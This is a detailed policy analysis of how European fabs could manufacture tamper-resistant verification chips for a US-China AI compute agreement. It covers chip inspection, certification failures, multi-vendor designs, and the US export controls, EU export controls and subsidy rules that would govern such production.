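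Imaging a few dozen chips could be enough if the inspectors have guarded the masks. One mask can print about 30 chips of this size at once, and a saboteur might alter only one of the 30 positions. Inspectors could therefore image one chip from each position, which would take ten microscopes about four months. If nobody had changed the masks during production, those 30 chips would show the printed pattern of all ten million. If the inspectors had not guarded the masks, they would need chips from many different boxes, because the fab could have used a second set of masks for the chips in some boxes.

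### What certification can miss

Chipmakers can already have their products checked independently under Common Criteria, an international security standard. The company states which attacks its product should withstand, a licensed laboratory tests it, and a government agency reviews the results and issues a certificate. For the more demanding chip certificates, evaluators also visit the sites where the chip is designed, made and packaged. They check who can enter, how staff handle secret data and what happens to rejected chips. A fab can have its site certified once and use the result for several products.

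A fab with such a certificate would already have many of the controls that Aarne and Petrie want. But evaluators visit only occasionally and do not normally delayer chips to look for Trojans. China also does not belong to the main international arrangement for recognising these certificates, so it would probably insist on its own evaluation.

Two flaws in certified Infineon products show what laboratories can overlook. A team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published the first, ROCA, in 2017. Infineon's software created some encryption keys from prime numbers with a hidden pattern. Anyone with the public key could use the pattern to calculate the secret key, for tens of thousands of dollars or less at common key lengths. The software had been in use since at least 2012. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

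Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published the second flaw, EUCLEAK, in 2024. When an affected chip signed a message, the duration of one step of the calculation depended on secret numbers. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe and recovered the key. He needed physical access to the chip and equipment costing around €10,000. Evaluators had missed the flaw for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certification evaluations.

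The EUCLEAK attack requires physical access to the chip. This makes it the more worrying example for verification chips, because a government under inspection would have thousands of them in its own buildings, whereas someone attacking a bank card has to steal it first. Only the enclosure and the inspectors' visits would protect the verification chips from such an attack.

Neither flaw appears to have been deliberate. Delayering would not have found either, because the chips matched their designs. Outside researchers discovered both, so Aarne and Petrie's suggestion of giving randomly selected devices to security researchers seems especially valuable. It would work best with an open design, because researchers could study the source code as well as the chip.

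### Who should do the checking

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the possible attacks from design through manufacturing and the defences against them. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose failure would do the most damage. Verification chips would clearly belong in that group. Their small number would make strict checks easier, because a fab could treat a few days' output very differently from the rest of its work.

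Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. Ilhan works at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Aytunç Ilhan*. Equipment makers could help such an authority because they know what normal machine records look like. They also would not want to upset their many customers in the chip industry.

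A neutral authority could observe the fab, but each government should still take some finished chips to its own laboratory. Neither government would then have to trust a European laboratory, which might itself have government ties. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, for example, took part in the Puschner study.

The laboratories might disagree. If the Chinese laboratory reported a Trojan and the American one did not, nobody could re-examine the chip, because the test would have destroyed it. The agreement should require laboratories to keep their images and set aside sealed chips from the same wafer and mask position, so that others could repeat the test. It should also specify how many false alarms to expect. Otherwise, either government could use a speck of dust mistaken for a Trojan as an excuse to leave the agreement.

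### Using chips from rival makers

The governments could also reduce their dependence on any one fab. Split manufacturing, in which one fab makes the transistors and the lowest wires and another adds the upper wiring, would be the least suitable way to do this. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that the technique works, with a performance loss of about 5%, but that it is difficult to find two fabs with compatible processes that are willing to cooperate. Split manufacturing protects a chip by hiding part of its design from the first fab, and the survey adds that it offers no security if the attacker already knows the whole circuit. Both governments would know the circuit of a verification chip, and an open design would be available to everyone.

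Using several complete chips from different makers is more promising. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes a prototype with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, each with chips from three manufacturers. The chips in a group create a key together, but each holds only a share of it. They can sign a message without putting the shares together, so a spy would have to compromise all three chips to steal the key. A poor random number from one chip would not ruin the key, because the other two also contribute to it.

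If each of three chips independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of all three being compromised would be 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The chances are independent only if the chips come from separate supply chains, and using different brands may not ensure that. Infineon, for example, developed its newest security chips with TSMC, so an Infineon chip and a rival's could come from the same fab.

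The extra security added little time. Signing took about half a second regardless of the number of chips in the group, not counting some calculations the chips could do in advance. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and adding chips increased this by less than 1%. Creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one, but a device would rarely need to create one. All 40 groups together could produce 77 signatures a second, which is plenty for signing occasional records but far too slow for signing each piece of network traffic. The team did not report the cost, but it should rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

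A verification device could contain one American, one Chinese and one European chip. If all three had to sign each record, no government's chip could be left out, but the failure of any one chip, whether from wear or sabotage, would stop the device. Requiring only two signatures would let the device survive one failure, but the American and European chips could then sign a false record without the Chinese one. Beijing might find that unacceptable if it sees Europe as an American ally.

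Every chip that checks the traffic from a tap has to read it, so splitting a key does not protect that traffic. A compromised chip could hide stolen data in its output. Aarne and Petrie's paired processors, which lock the device if their outputs differ, would guard against this but could double the cost of the security hardware, for example from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps two nested boxes, one made by each bloc.

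If the United States and China each made their own processor, the European fab would only have to make the circuit that compares the processors' outputs. In a slow device that signs records, this circuit could be a small, simple 130 nm chip, which inspectors could image far more thoroughly than a guarantee processor. In a tap, the circuit would have to be made on a much newer process to keep up with the traffic.

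## What power does the United States have over each fab?

The United States could probably stop any of the five European candidates from making verification chips, because they all depend on American machines and software. For most of them, the US government would need a new rule to do so. Under current rules, a chip made at 22 nm or above would mainly need a US licence if Huawei or another blacklisted Chinese company were involved. A 12 nm chip from ESMC faces a stricter test, which depends more on who designed the chip than on what it does. GlobalFoundries is the most exposed because the US government can also pressure its American headquarters.

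### How US law reaches a fab in Europe

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of dual-use items, meaning products or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. They apply to anything that originates in the United States or passes through it, and to some things made entirely abroad (Mondaq, *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes And Renames Descriptions*, 2022).

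A European chip could come under the EAR by entering the United States. An American laboratory that tested a sample and then sent it to a Chinese laboratory would be exporting the chip from the United States. The EAR also cover unpublished design files, so American engineers might need a licence to share them with Chinese colleagues. The EAR generally exempt technology that is already public, which is another advantage of an open design.

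Foreign products also fall under the EAR if controlled American content makes up at least 25% of them, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. This rule would rarely apply to a bare chip from Dresden, which contains hardly any American parts, but it could apply to a finished network tap that combined a European chip with an American receiver.

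The foreign direct product rule reaches much further because it can cover a product made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains nothing American and never enters the United States, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. IHP's open-source design tools would not keep its chips outside the rule, because the machines in its cleanroom count too.

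But the rule has several versions, each limited to certain products, buyers or countries. The version most likely to affect verification chips dates from August 2020 and concerns Huawei. Even a 180 nm sensor from X-FAB could need a US licence if Huawei bought it or built it into its servers. A sale to another Chinese company might still need a licence if that company's technicians fitted the sensors into Huawei equipment. Another version covers products that the United States controls for national security reasons, which can include chips with strong encryption. Many commercial encryption products qualify for exceptions, but the maker of a root of trust would have to check whether its chip does.

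Testing the devices on advanced Chinese chips could also create legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that almost any dealings in advanced Chinese-designed AI chips, including storing or transporting them, could break US law. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that BIS named three of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. A European company that wanted an Ascend server in its laboratory to see how a sensor fitted would be wise to ask for US permission first.

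American staff are a smaller problem. Rules from 2022 prohibit Americans anywhere in the world from supporting Chinese fabs that make certain advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). BIS revised the rules a year later to avoid unduly stopping Americans from working for companies based in closely allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). American engineers could therefore probably work on verification chips at any of the five European fabs. But if each bloc made its own processor for a paired device, they might not be allowed to help a Chinese fab fix a fault in its processor.

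### Why GlobalFoundries is the most exposed

Export law mostly applies to products rather than to the companies that own the fabs, so a wafer made in Dresden is not an American export just because GlobalFoundries has its headquarters in New York. The US government influences the company more through money than through export law.

The Commerce Department has offered GlobalFoundries up to about $2.2 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the American chip industry. The largest award, up to $1.5 billion, is for plants in New York and Vermont. In October 2026 the department redirected up to $955 million of that award to optical chips, silicon-germanium and packaging, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. A second award, for quantum computing research, became final on 8 September 2026. It is worth up to $375 million over five years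 if the company reaches agreed milestones, according to GlobalFoundries (2026). The department also signed a letter of intent in July to provide another $300 million for research on optical chips.

The US government is receiving shares in GlobalFoundries. With the quantum award, it required a stake of about 1%, which FedScoop's *Commerce announces $2 billion in quantum computing incentives for nine companies* describes as non-controlling. An agreement for about 1% also accompanied the July letter of intent, according to Asianet Newsable's *GlobalFoundries Gets $300M CHIPS Award Boost From Trump Administration*, and the October agreement provides for about 4%. The three stakes together would be far too small to outvote Mubadala, but GlobalFoundries would risk a lot of American money if it defied Washington over a verification order worth perhaps $12 million. It is also due to run two new fabs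 in New York under a US-Japan programme worth up to $21 billion.

*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) mentions no conditions on business in China, but the CHIPS Act restricts companies that receive manufacturing grants. For ten years they may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China, and the U.S. government can reclaim the money if they do certain sensitive research with Chinese organisations. Making chips in Dresden would not break the limit on expansion, but GlobalFoundries would probably want written confirmation that helping a joint American and Chinese design team would not break the research condition.

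In November 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for 74 unlicensed shipments to SJ Semiconductor, a blacklisted Chinese packaging company (*BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries For 74 Shipments*, 2024). The shipments contained about 5,700 wafers worth $17.1 million. According to BIS, GlobalFoundries exported them from the United States, so they did not come directly from Dresden. The announcement does not appear to name the American fab.

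The United States fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for unauthorized shipments to SJ Semiconductor, which was packaging chips for one of GlobalFoundries' customers, according to AnySilicon's *GlobalFoundries Fined $500,000 for Unauthorized Chip Shipments* (2024). Linklaters' *Due Diligence in China's Semiconductor Value Chain* attributes the shipments, which continued from February 2021 to October 2022, to a clerical error. GlobalFoundries reported the violations itself, and the fine was less than 3% of the wafers' value. But the shipments contained more wafers than the 4,100 needed for ten million small verification chips, which would also have to be packaged. GlobalFoundries' lawyers would probably check every packaging and testing site in the plan.

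### How the foundry due-diligence rule works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule in January 2025 to stop foundries from unknowingly making restricted AI chips. TSMC had made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company, that turned out to be parts of Huawei accelerators. According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025), foundries struggle to judge a chip's performance from its design files, and customers may misrepresent it. BIS therefore based the rule on the process node and the number of transistors, which are easier to check.

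A foundry outside China would apply the original rule as follows:

1. If it makes a logic chip at the 16/14 nm node or below, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence for any destination.
2. The presumption falls away if BIS has approved the designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Infineon, NXP and Google's parent, Alphabet.
3. A designer can also be "authorized" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain allied countries and has no Chinese parent. It must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
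4. If the designer does not qualify, the foundry or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished package has few enough transistors. The basic limit is 30 billion.
5. If none of these exceptions applies, the foundry needs a US licence.

The rule's status was unclear for more than a year. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a related Biden-era rule that had created the worldwide licence requirement. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, asked the administration to confirm that foundries still had to comply. He wrote that they had generally complied anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

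In November 2026, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and moved the licence requirement for foundries to a different part of the EAR, which was one of Moolenaar's suggestions. The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and could still revise it.

The rule also removed the transistor-count exception for designers located in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It did the same for designers from several other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status, and Chinese companies cannot get either.

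### Would a 12 nm chip from ESMC be restricted?

ESMC would have to presume that a 12 nm verification chip was restricted, however small, though the presumption would almost certainly be wrong. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, had about 21 billion transistors on 815 mm² of 12 nm silicon. At that density, a 40 mm² guarantee processor would have about one billion transistors, far below the limit of 30 billion.

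A guarantee processor would also have far too little computing power to count as a restricted AI chip. BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance, which combines the number of calculations per second with the size of the numbers involved. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A guarantee processor able to double-check one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units might score about 190. A chip must score at least 1,600 to be restricted as an AI chip, and the November rule did not change that threshold, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

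The result would therefore depend on the designer:

| Designer of the 12 nm chip | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Infineon, NXP or Alphabet | The presumption does not apply |
| A new European company with no Chinese parent | It can apply for approval, or ESMC can rely on the transistor count |
| A company in China, or one with a Chinese parent | ESMC needs a US licence |

None of these rows clearly covers a joint American and Chinese team. The simplest solution would be for both governments to agree on a specification and for Infineon to be the official designer. Infineon already has approval and owns a tenth of ESMC. The parties would have to tell BIS about the Chinese engineers, because hiding their role would look like the evasion the rule is meant to prevent.

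A new company would have to plan further ahead, because the 2025 rule authorizes a designer for only 180 days after it applies for approval, and an open guarantee processor could take years to design. The company could also rely on the transistor count, which TSMC (ESMC's majority owner) or the packaging company Amkor could confirm. BIS has approved both to do this, though it is unclear whether TSMC's approval extends to ESMC.

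A 22 or 28 nm chip avoids all of this because the presumption covers only chips made at 16/14 nm or below. It therefore doesn't apply to GlobalFoundries' current processes in Dresden, ESMC's older line, or the fabs of Infineon, X-FAB and IHP. A Chinese company could help design a 22 nm verification chip without overcoming the presumption, although the Huawei rule would still apply. This is a strong legal argument for choosing 22 nm, even if the chips have to be larger.

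GlobalFoundries' planned FDX Fusion process may be a borderline case because of its density, so the company would need BIS to rule on it.

### What Washington could change

BIS can change its export rules quickly because US law exempts them from the usual public comment period and the usual delay before taking effect, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS released the November foundry rule only three days before it took effect. The rules could therefore change while the first verification chips were still being made.

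The affiliates rule, which BIS published in September 2025, would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign companies that they own at least 50% of. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), stakes are added together, so 30% held by one blacklisted company and 20% held by another would be enough. The test is ownership rather than control. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for one year and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, after which the rule could take effect again.

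The affiliates rule should not affect the five European candidates directly, since no blacklisted Chinese company owns half of any of them. Nexperia, by contrast, belongs to the blacklisted company Wingtech. The rule would mainly matter in China, where a data centre or installation company might belong to a blacklisted group. The rule's future depends on diplomacy. The United States suspended it in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

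BIS could also extend the foundry presumption to 22 and 28 nm, or write a new foreign direct product rule for verification chips. Either change could stop sales from all five candidates, depending on how BIS worded it.

The most drastic step would be to cut off a fab's supply of machines and software. Since December 2024, US rules have covered some types of foreign-made chipmaking machines if they contain any American chip, and BIS presumes that they all do. These rules currently target China and certain blacklisted fabs. If BIS applied them to Germany, they could cover Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones. BIS also treats a new software licence key as a new export, so a fab could lose access to design software when its licence came up for renewal. Treating an ally this way would badly damage relations with Europe, so a narrower rule against the chips themselves seems more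 likely.

Congress could pass a law pressing allies to match American controls, but this would usually take longer than a BIS rule.

The table shows how the presumption applies to each candidate and where else Washington has influence. The last column is partly inference.

| Candidate | Does the 16/14 nm presumption apply? | Other American influence |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries Dresden | Not to current processes; unclear for FDX Fusion | Headquarters, subsidies and shares |
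| ESMC | Yes at 16/12 nm, no at 28/22 nm | TSMC's American fabs, and its annual US licence for Nanjing |
| Infineon | Not in its own Dresden fab | BIS could remove it from the list of approved designers |
| X-FAB | No | Its fab in Texas |
| IHP | No | Little beyond machines, parts and software |

IHP is the least exposed to US pressure because it has no large American business to protect, but it could also make the fewest chips of the candidates.

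### What a US licence or waiver would have to cover

A licence for one shipment would not be enough. If the two governments wanted production to continue for years, the United States would have to permit:

- the exchange of design files and technical advice between American, Chinese and European engineers
- production at the chosen node, whatever the nationality of the designers
- delivery to Huawei and other listed companies, including their subsidiaries, and installation in their servers
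- the movement of samples between laboratories, and inspectors' access to any controlled technology in the fab
- spare chips, repairs and software updates for as long as the agreement lasted
- the supply of American machines, parts and software to the fab.

A later administration could easily withdraw an ordinary licence, since BIS can suspend or revoke one without notice. An exception written into the EAR would be somewhat safer, but a later administration could remove that too. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and four months later the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule then removed two licence exceptions and a special authorisation for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

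BIS can also change what a rule means without changing its words. Since 2023 the EAR have restricted advanced chips supplied "for an entity" based in China. Many companies thought Chinese customers could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. BIS now says the phrase always covered chips abroad if Chinese companies were the main users. A waiver for verification chips would therefore have to define its terms carefully, including who counts as the designer, the buyer and the user.

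A treaty would carry more political weight, but American presidents have withdrawn from arms-control treaties without a Senate vote, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. An act of Congress exempting verification chips from export controls would be harder to undo, because a president could not repeal it alone. But it would be hard to pass, because many members of Congress want stricter controls on China.

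The parties could reduce the risk by having most of the chips made early. A large fab would have enough capacity to make several years' supply of spares at the start. The parties could also agree on at least six months' notice before any withdrawal, which would give the fab time to finish the wafers in production and send them for packaging. The devices would still need software updates, so the waiver should allow a body outside the United States to write and sign them.

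## What would European and German export rules allow?

European and German export rules would probably allow a German fab to make verification chips for both the United States and China. Sensors and chips that only sign records should not need a licence. Chips that encrypt data would need one for export to China, and the German government would decide whether to grant it. Chinese inspectors could see most of what they needed in the fab, but they might need a licence to take some of it home.

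Suppose a fab in Dresden accepts an order for ten million chips, ships them to the United States and China, and admits inspectors from both countries. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers exports of dual-use items and related technical assistance. It applies when chips or technical information leave the EU, and sometimes when a company gives a foreign visitor technical assistance inside the EU, but it does not restrict manufacturing.

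### Which chips would need a licence?

An exporter needs a licence for anything on the regulation's control list, whatever the destination. A new version of the list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the export-control software company AEB. The new version covers more integrated circuits and adds certain information-security libraries. The previous version, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), shows how the list would probably treat verification chips, though designers would have to check each entry against the new version.

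The 2025 list covers AI chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more, whereas the American threshold is 1,600. A guarantee processor would score about 190 by the earlier estimate. The EU has no equivalent of the American presumption about small process nodes, so a 12 nm chip from ESMC would face the same tests as a 22 nm one. An older entry covers "neural network integrated circuits" with no minimum performance, so the exporter might want an official ruling that a guarantee processor does not fall under it.

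The rules on cryptography matter more. The list covers products that use standard encryption to keep data secret if the key is longer than 56 bits, and modern keys have at least 128. But it exempts digital signatures, authentication and checks that data has not changed, which are the main functions of a root of trust. A chip limited to those functions would need no licence. OpenTitan can also encrypt data, so to qualify for the exemption, its designers would have to remove that function or lock it behind a secure activation procedure.

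A tap that encrypts the traffic it copies, or a guarantee processor that encrypts its logs, would almost certainly be on the list. The list exempts encryption products that anyone can buy in a shop, but these chips would be custom-made. It also exempts many smart cards, mainly those that protect personal data or cannot be reprogrammed. Infineon might therefore need a licence to export a verification chip, even if the chip were based on a design that it sells freely in bank cards.

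Sensors should fall outside the list if their designers are careful. The list covers a chip that takes and processes 16-bit readings only if it takes more than 180 million a second, and the sensor described earlier takes one million. The list also covers many chips rated for temperatures above 125°C. X-FAB's processes work at up to 175°C, so the company should rate the sensor for no more than 125°C, which would be enough for a server.

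Prototypes could face stricter rules than the finished chips. Engineers often test a design on a field-programmable chip, whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture. The list covers these chips if they can receive or send at least 500 gigabits per second, and a tap on a server link must handle 800. Sending a prototype tap to a laboratory in Beijing might therefore require a licence even if it did no encryption.

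| Chip | On the EU control list? | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor that signs its readings | Probably not, if rated for 125°C or less | None |
| Root of trust that only signs and checks | Probably not | None |
| Root of trust that also encrypts | Probably | Individual licence |
| Tap or guarantee processor that encrypts | Almost certainly | Individual licence |

### Who would grant the licence?

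The country where the exporter is based decides whether to license an export. In Germany, applications go to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which reports to the economics ministry and would almost certainly refer such a political case to it.

Exports to the United States would be easy because a standing EU authorisation covers most listed items sent there. Neither that authorisation nor the one for encryption products covers China, so sending the same chip to China would require the German government's approval. China would probably demand a guarantee before accepting a German host.

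BAFA would consider what the chips are for, whether someone might divert them, and Germany's foreign and security policy. The EU has no general blacklist like the American one, which includes Huawei, so delivery to Huawei would not by itself trigger a licence requirement. But the EU has sanctioned some Chinese companies for supplying Russia, so the exporter would have to check every company that handled the chips.

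Packaging the chips at Amkor's plant in Portugal could involve a second European government. Moving them there from Dresden would not normally need a licence. But if a German exporter applied to ship them from Portugal to China, BAFA would have to consult the Portuguese authorities, who would have ten working days to object. An objection would bind Germany.

The choice of exporter also matters for X-FAB, which has its headquarters in Flanders. Belgium leaves these licences to its regions, so if the parent company exported the chips instead of the German subsidiary doing so, the Flemish government would decide. Flanders has a stricter rule for unlisted items. According to a European Commission (2026) notice on national measures, an exporter there needs a licence if it merely has grounds to suspect a use connected with weapons of mass destruction or a prohibited military use.

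Member states can also add items to their own lists. Other member states can then require licences to export those items, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Germany has added some export licence requirements this way, according to a Bundestag document.

The German government could block the export of a chip or sensor even if it appears on no control list and needs no licence. Under Germany's foreign trade law, the economics ministry can prohibit an individual transaction to avert a danger to the country's security or foreign relations, if the foreign and finance ministries agree. The order expires after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation.

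### Does the arms embargo on China apply?

In June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, European leaders meeting in Madrid declared an embargo on arms sales to China. The declaration is short and does not list the goods it covers, and each country decides how to apply it. A verification chip is not a weapon, so the embargo would not prohibit it directly.

The dual-use regulation could be a problem even if the hardware is unlisted. An unlisted item needs a licence if it is intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. The exporter must apply for a licence if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for such use. If the exporter already knows of the intended use, it must notify the authorities.

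China probably does not count as being under an arms embargo for this purpose. The regulation's definition, as reproduced by EU Monitor, refers to embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, among other formal acts. The Madrid declaration is neither, because it was a political statement by heads of government, made before the EU had a common foreign policy. Member states have not always read the clause the same way, but German practice appears to follow the narrow reading, which excludes China. Britain changed its version in 2022 to cover China, which suggests that the old wording did not.

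The clause would rarely apply to a verification chip even if China did count. "Military end-use" mainly means building an item into military equipment, or using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and monitoring a commercial data centre involves neither. The clause might apply to a chip in a cluster run by the Chinese armed forces, especially if the servers were designed for military use. The United States would want to monitor those clusters too, so the agreement should settle the point in advance. Using the same chip in civilian and military clusters would help, because a version designed for the military could fall under arms-export law instead.

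### What could Chinese inspectors see?

The list controls some technical information as well as goods. For most chips, it controls the process data only if the chip itself is on the electronics part of the list, and a verification chip usually would not be. The European Commission's list also exempts process design kits unless they include circuits for certain listed chips. So GlobalFoundries could probably show Chinese engineers its 22 nm design kit without an EU licence.

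If the chip is on the list because it encrypts data, the list also controls the information "required" to make it, which means only the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. Furnace temperatures have nothing specific to do with encryption, so furnace records should not need a licence. The circuit design and security test results may need one, and the list expressly includes technical data from evaluations of encryption products. A German laboratory that found a weakness in a tap might therefore need a licence to send its report to Beijing.

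A few kinds of process data are more sensitive:

- IHP's fast silicon-germanium transistors fall under a separate entry for the technology behind high-frequency devices. The institute might need a licence to share their full recipe, though it could show the steps for ordinary transistors.
- A guarantee processor may contain a processor core that does more than eight 16-bit multiplications and additions at once. The list can control the technology for such a core even when the chip itself is unlisted.
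- Information peculiar to listed chips remains controlled when the fab uses it for unlisted ones. If GlobalFoundries used a special process step to harden defence chips against radiation, it might have to hide that step from inspectors.

Publication would remove many of these problems because the controls do not apply to technology in the public domain. If a guarantee processor's design files were published, they could go to both countries without a licence. IHP's open process design kit has the same advantage.

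Whether sharing controlled data with inspectors counts as an export also depends on how they receive it. A company exports the data if it emails it to Beijing or puts it on a server that people there can open. Showing the data on a screen in Dresden is not normally an export, but an inspector who took a copy home would be exporting it. The fab could give inspectors a reading room with no internet connection and let them take out only agreed notes or hashes.

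Technical assistance includes advice, training and passing on practical knowledge, so an explanation from a fab engineer could count. The rules cover help given to a foreign resident who is only temporarily in the EU, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *The new EU dual use regulation enters into force*. But they require a licence only when the help concerns a listed item that the authorities have said may be for weapons of mass destruction or one of the prohibited military uses. A provider that already knows of such a use must report it. Explaining how the fab makes a chip for civilian data centres should therefore be allowed, unless Germany decides that the inspectors have another purpose.

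Export rules might be more of a problem for the inspectors' own laboratories. The 2025 list includes some electron microscopes designed to image chips, and software that reconstructs a chip's layout or circuit from the microscopes' images. A European company would need a licence to sell these tools to a Chinese laboratory that wanted to delayer verification chips. China could use its own tools, or the software could be open source, which the list exempts. The list might not cover software that only compared images with an approved layout.

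### Would EU law protect the fab from American rules?

The EU's 1996 blocking statute, a law against foreign sanctions that reach into Europe, does not cover American export controls on China. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the Commission gives them permission. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for losses those laws cause.

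The annex lists only American measures against Cuba and Iran, not the Export Administration Regulations, so a German fab can legally obey a US order to stop sending chips to China. The Commission could add the regulations through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states in the Council object.

Adding them would leave the fab worse off, because ESMC and GlobalFoundries' German companies would have to choose between breaking European law and losing access to American machines and software. European companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and many left Iran despite the statute. A written American exemption for verification chips would be much more useful.

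### Could a Chinese company own part of the fab?

The German government would almost certainly block such a purchase. A buyer from outside the EU must notify the economics ministry before acquiring 20% or more of a German chipmaker, and the government can prohibit the purchase if it threatens public order or security. The government can also review a smaller stake if it comes with extra board seats, vetoes or special access to information.

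In November 2022 the government blocked two purchases on the same day. The first was the €85 million sale of Elmos's chip fab in Dortmund to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese parent. The fab made car chips with an old process, and the ministry had earlier indicated it would approve the deal. The second was a Chinese investment in ERS Electronic, a small company near Munich that makes equipment to control wafer temperature during tests.

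The Elmos decision is a useful precedent because the fab's technology was well behind that of Chinese fabs, which suggests that Berlin cared more about control over a German factory than about the loss of secrets. The government later allowed Elmos to sell the fab to Littelfuse, an American company, so from Beijing's point of view German investment screening is not neutral.

Attitudes have probably hardened since then, particularly after the Dutch government intervened at Chinese-owned Nexperia in 2025. Chinese shares in a verification fab would therefore be a poor way to build trust. The agreement could instead give China and the United States the same right to inspect production, without giving either any votes in the company. Such a contract should not count as an acquisition, though the German government would still want to approve the inspectors.

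### What conditions come with EU subsidies?

The Chips Act, an EU law from 2023, helps member states subsidise new kinds of chip production. In December 2025 the European Commission approved €495 million in German aid for GlobalFoundries in Dresden and €128 million for X-FAB in Erfurt. The conditions appear to resemble those on ESMC's 2024 aid, including a promise to accept "priority-rated orders" in a supply crisis.

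EU crisis orders could delay verification chips. If the Council declares a crisis, the Commission can tell a subsidised fab to make chips for critical sectors, such as health or energy, before it fills other orders. The fab must charge a fair price and does not have to compensate customers whose chips arrive late. The Commission appears not to have issued any such order so far. A delay of a few weeks would be tolerable if both governments had spare devices, but either government might suspect a political motive if the delay came during a dispute.

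The Commission probably could not use this power to speed up production of verification chips, since a diplomatic deadline is not a shortage in a critical sector. The law also requires a subsidised fab to guarantee that foreign public-service obligations will not stop it from filling priority orders. An agreement that gave Washington and Beijing first claim on the fab's capacity could conflict with this guarantee. Reserving a fixed number of wafers a month under an ordinary contract should be safer.

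The law may soon change. In June 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0*, which is meant to support advanced production and reduce dependence on other countries. According to the legislative tracker BILL, it would replace the current law but still allow priority orders and common purchasing in crises. Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes* quotes a speaker who says that most of the current instruments would stay the same.

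The proposal would also let governments support more than wafer production. Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026) mentions manufacturing equipment and specialty materials. If packaging and testing also qualified, a government might be able to subsidise a secure European site where inspectors could watch these final steps. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late November 2026, and the EU institutions aim to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027. An agreement reached before adoption would have to work under both the old law and the new one.

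### What would the agreement need from Berlin and Brussels?

The most practical existing permission is the "large project authorisation" under EU law, which lets one exporter send a type of item to named users throughout a long project. It normally lasts up to four years, but BAFA can grant a longer term if the project justifies it. One licence could cover the chips, spare parts and controlled design files, although the exporter would have to report to BAFA and the government could still suspend the licence.

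Changing the control list itself would be harder. The Commission can amend the list through delegated acts, but the entries on encryption come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group that includes Russia and decides by consensus. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* explains how the EU can add items that some members of such groups block, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the first update that did so. That method might not help the EU remove an item that member states have promised to control.

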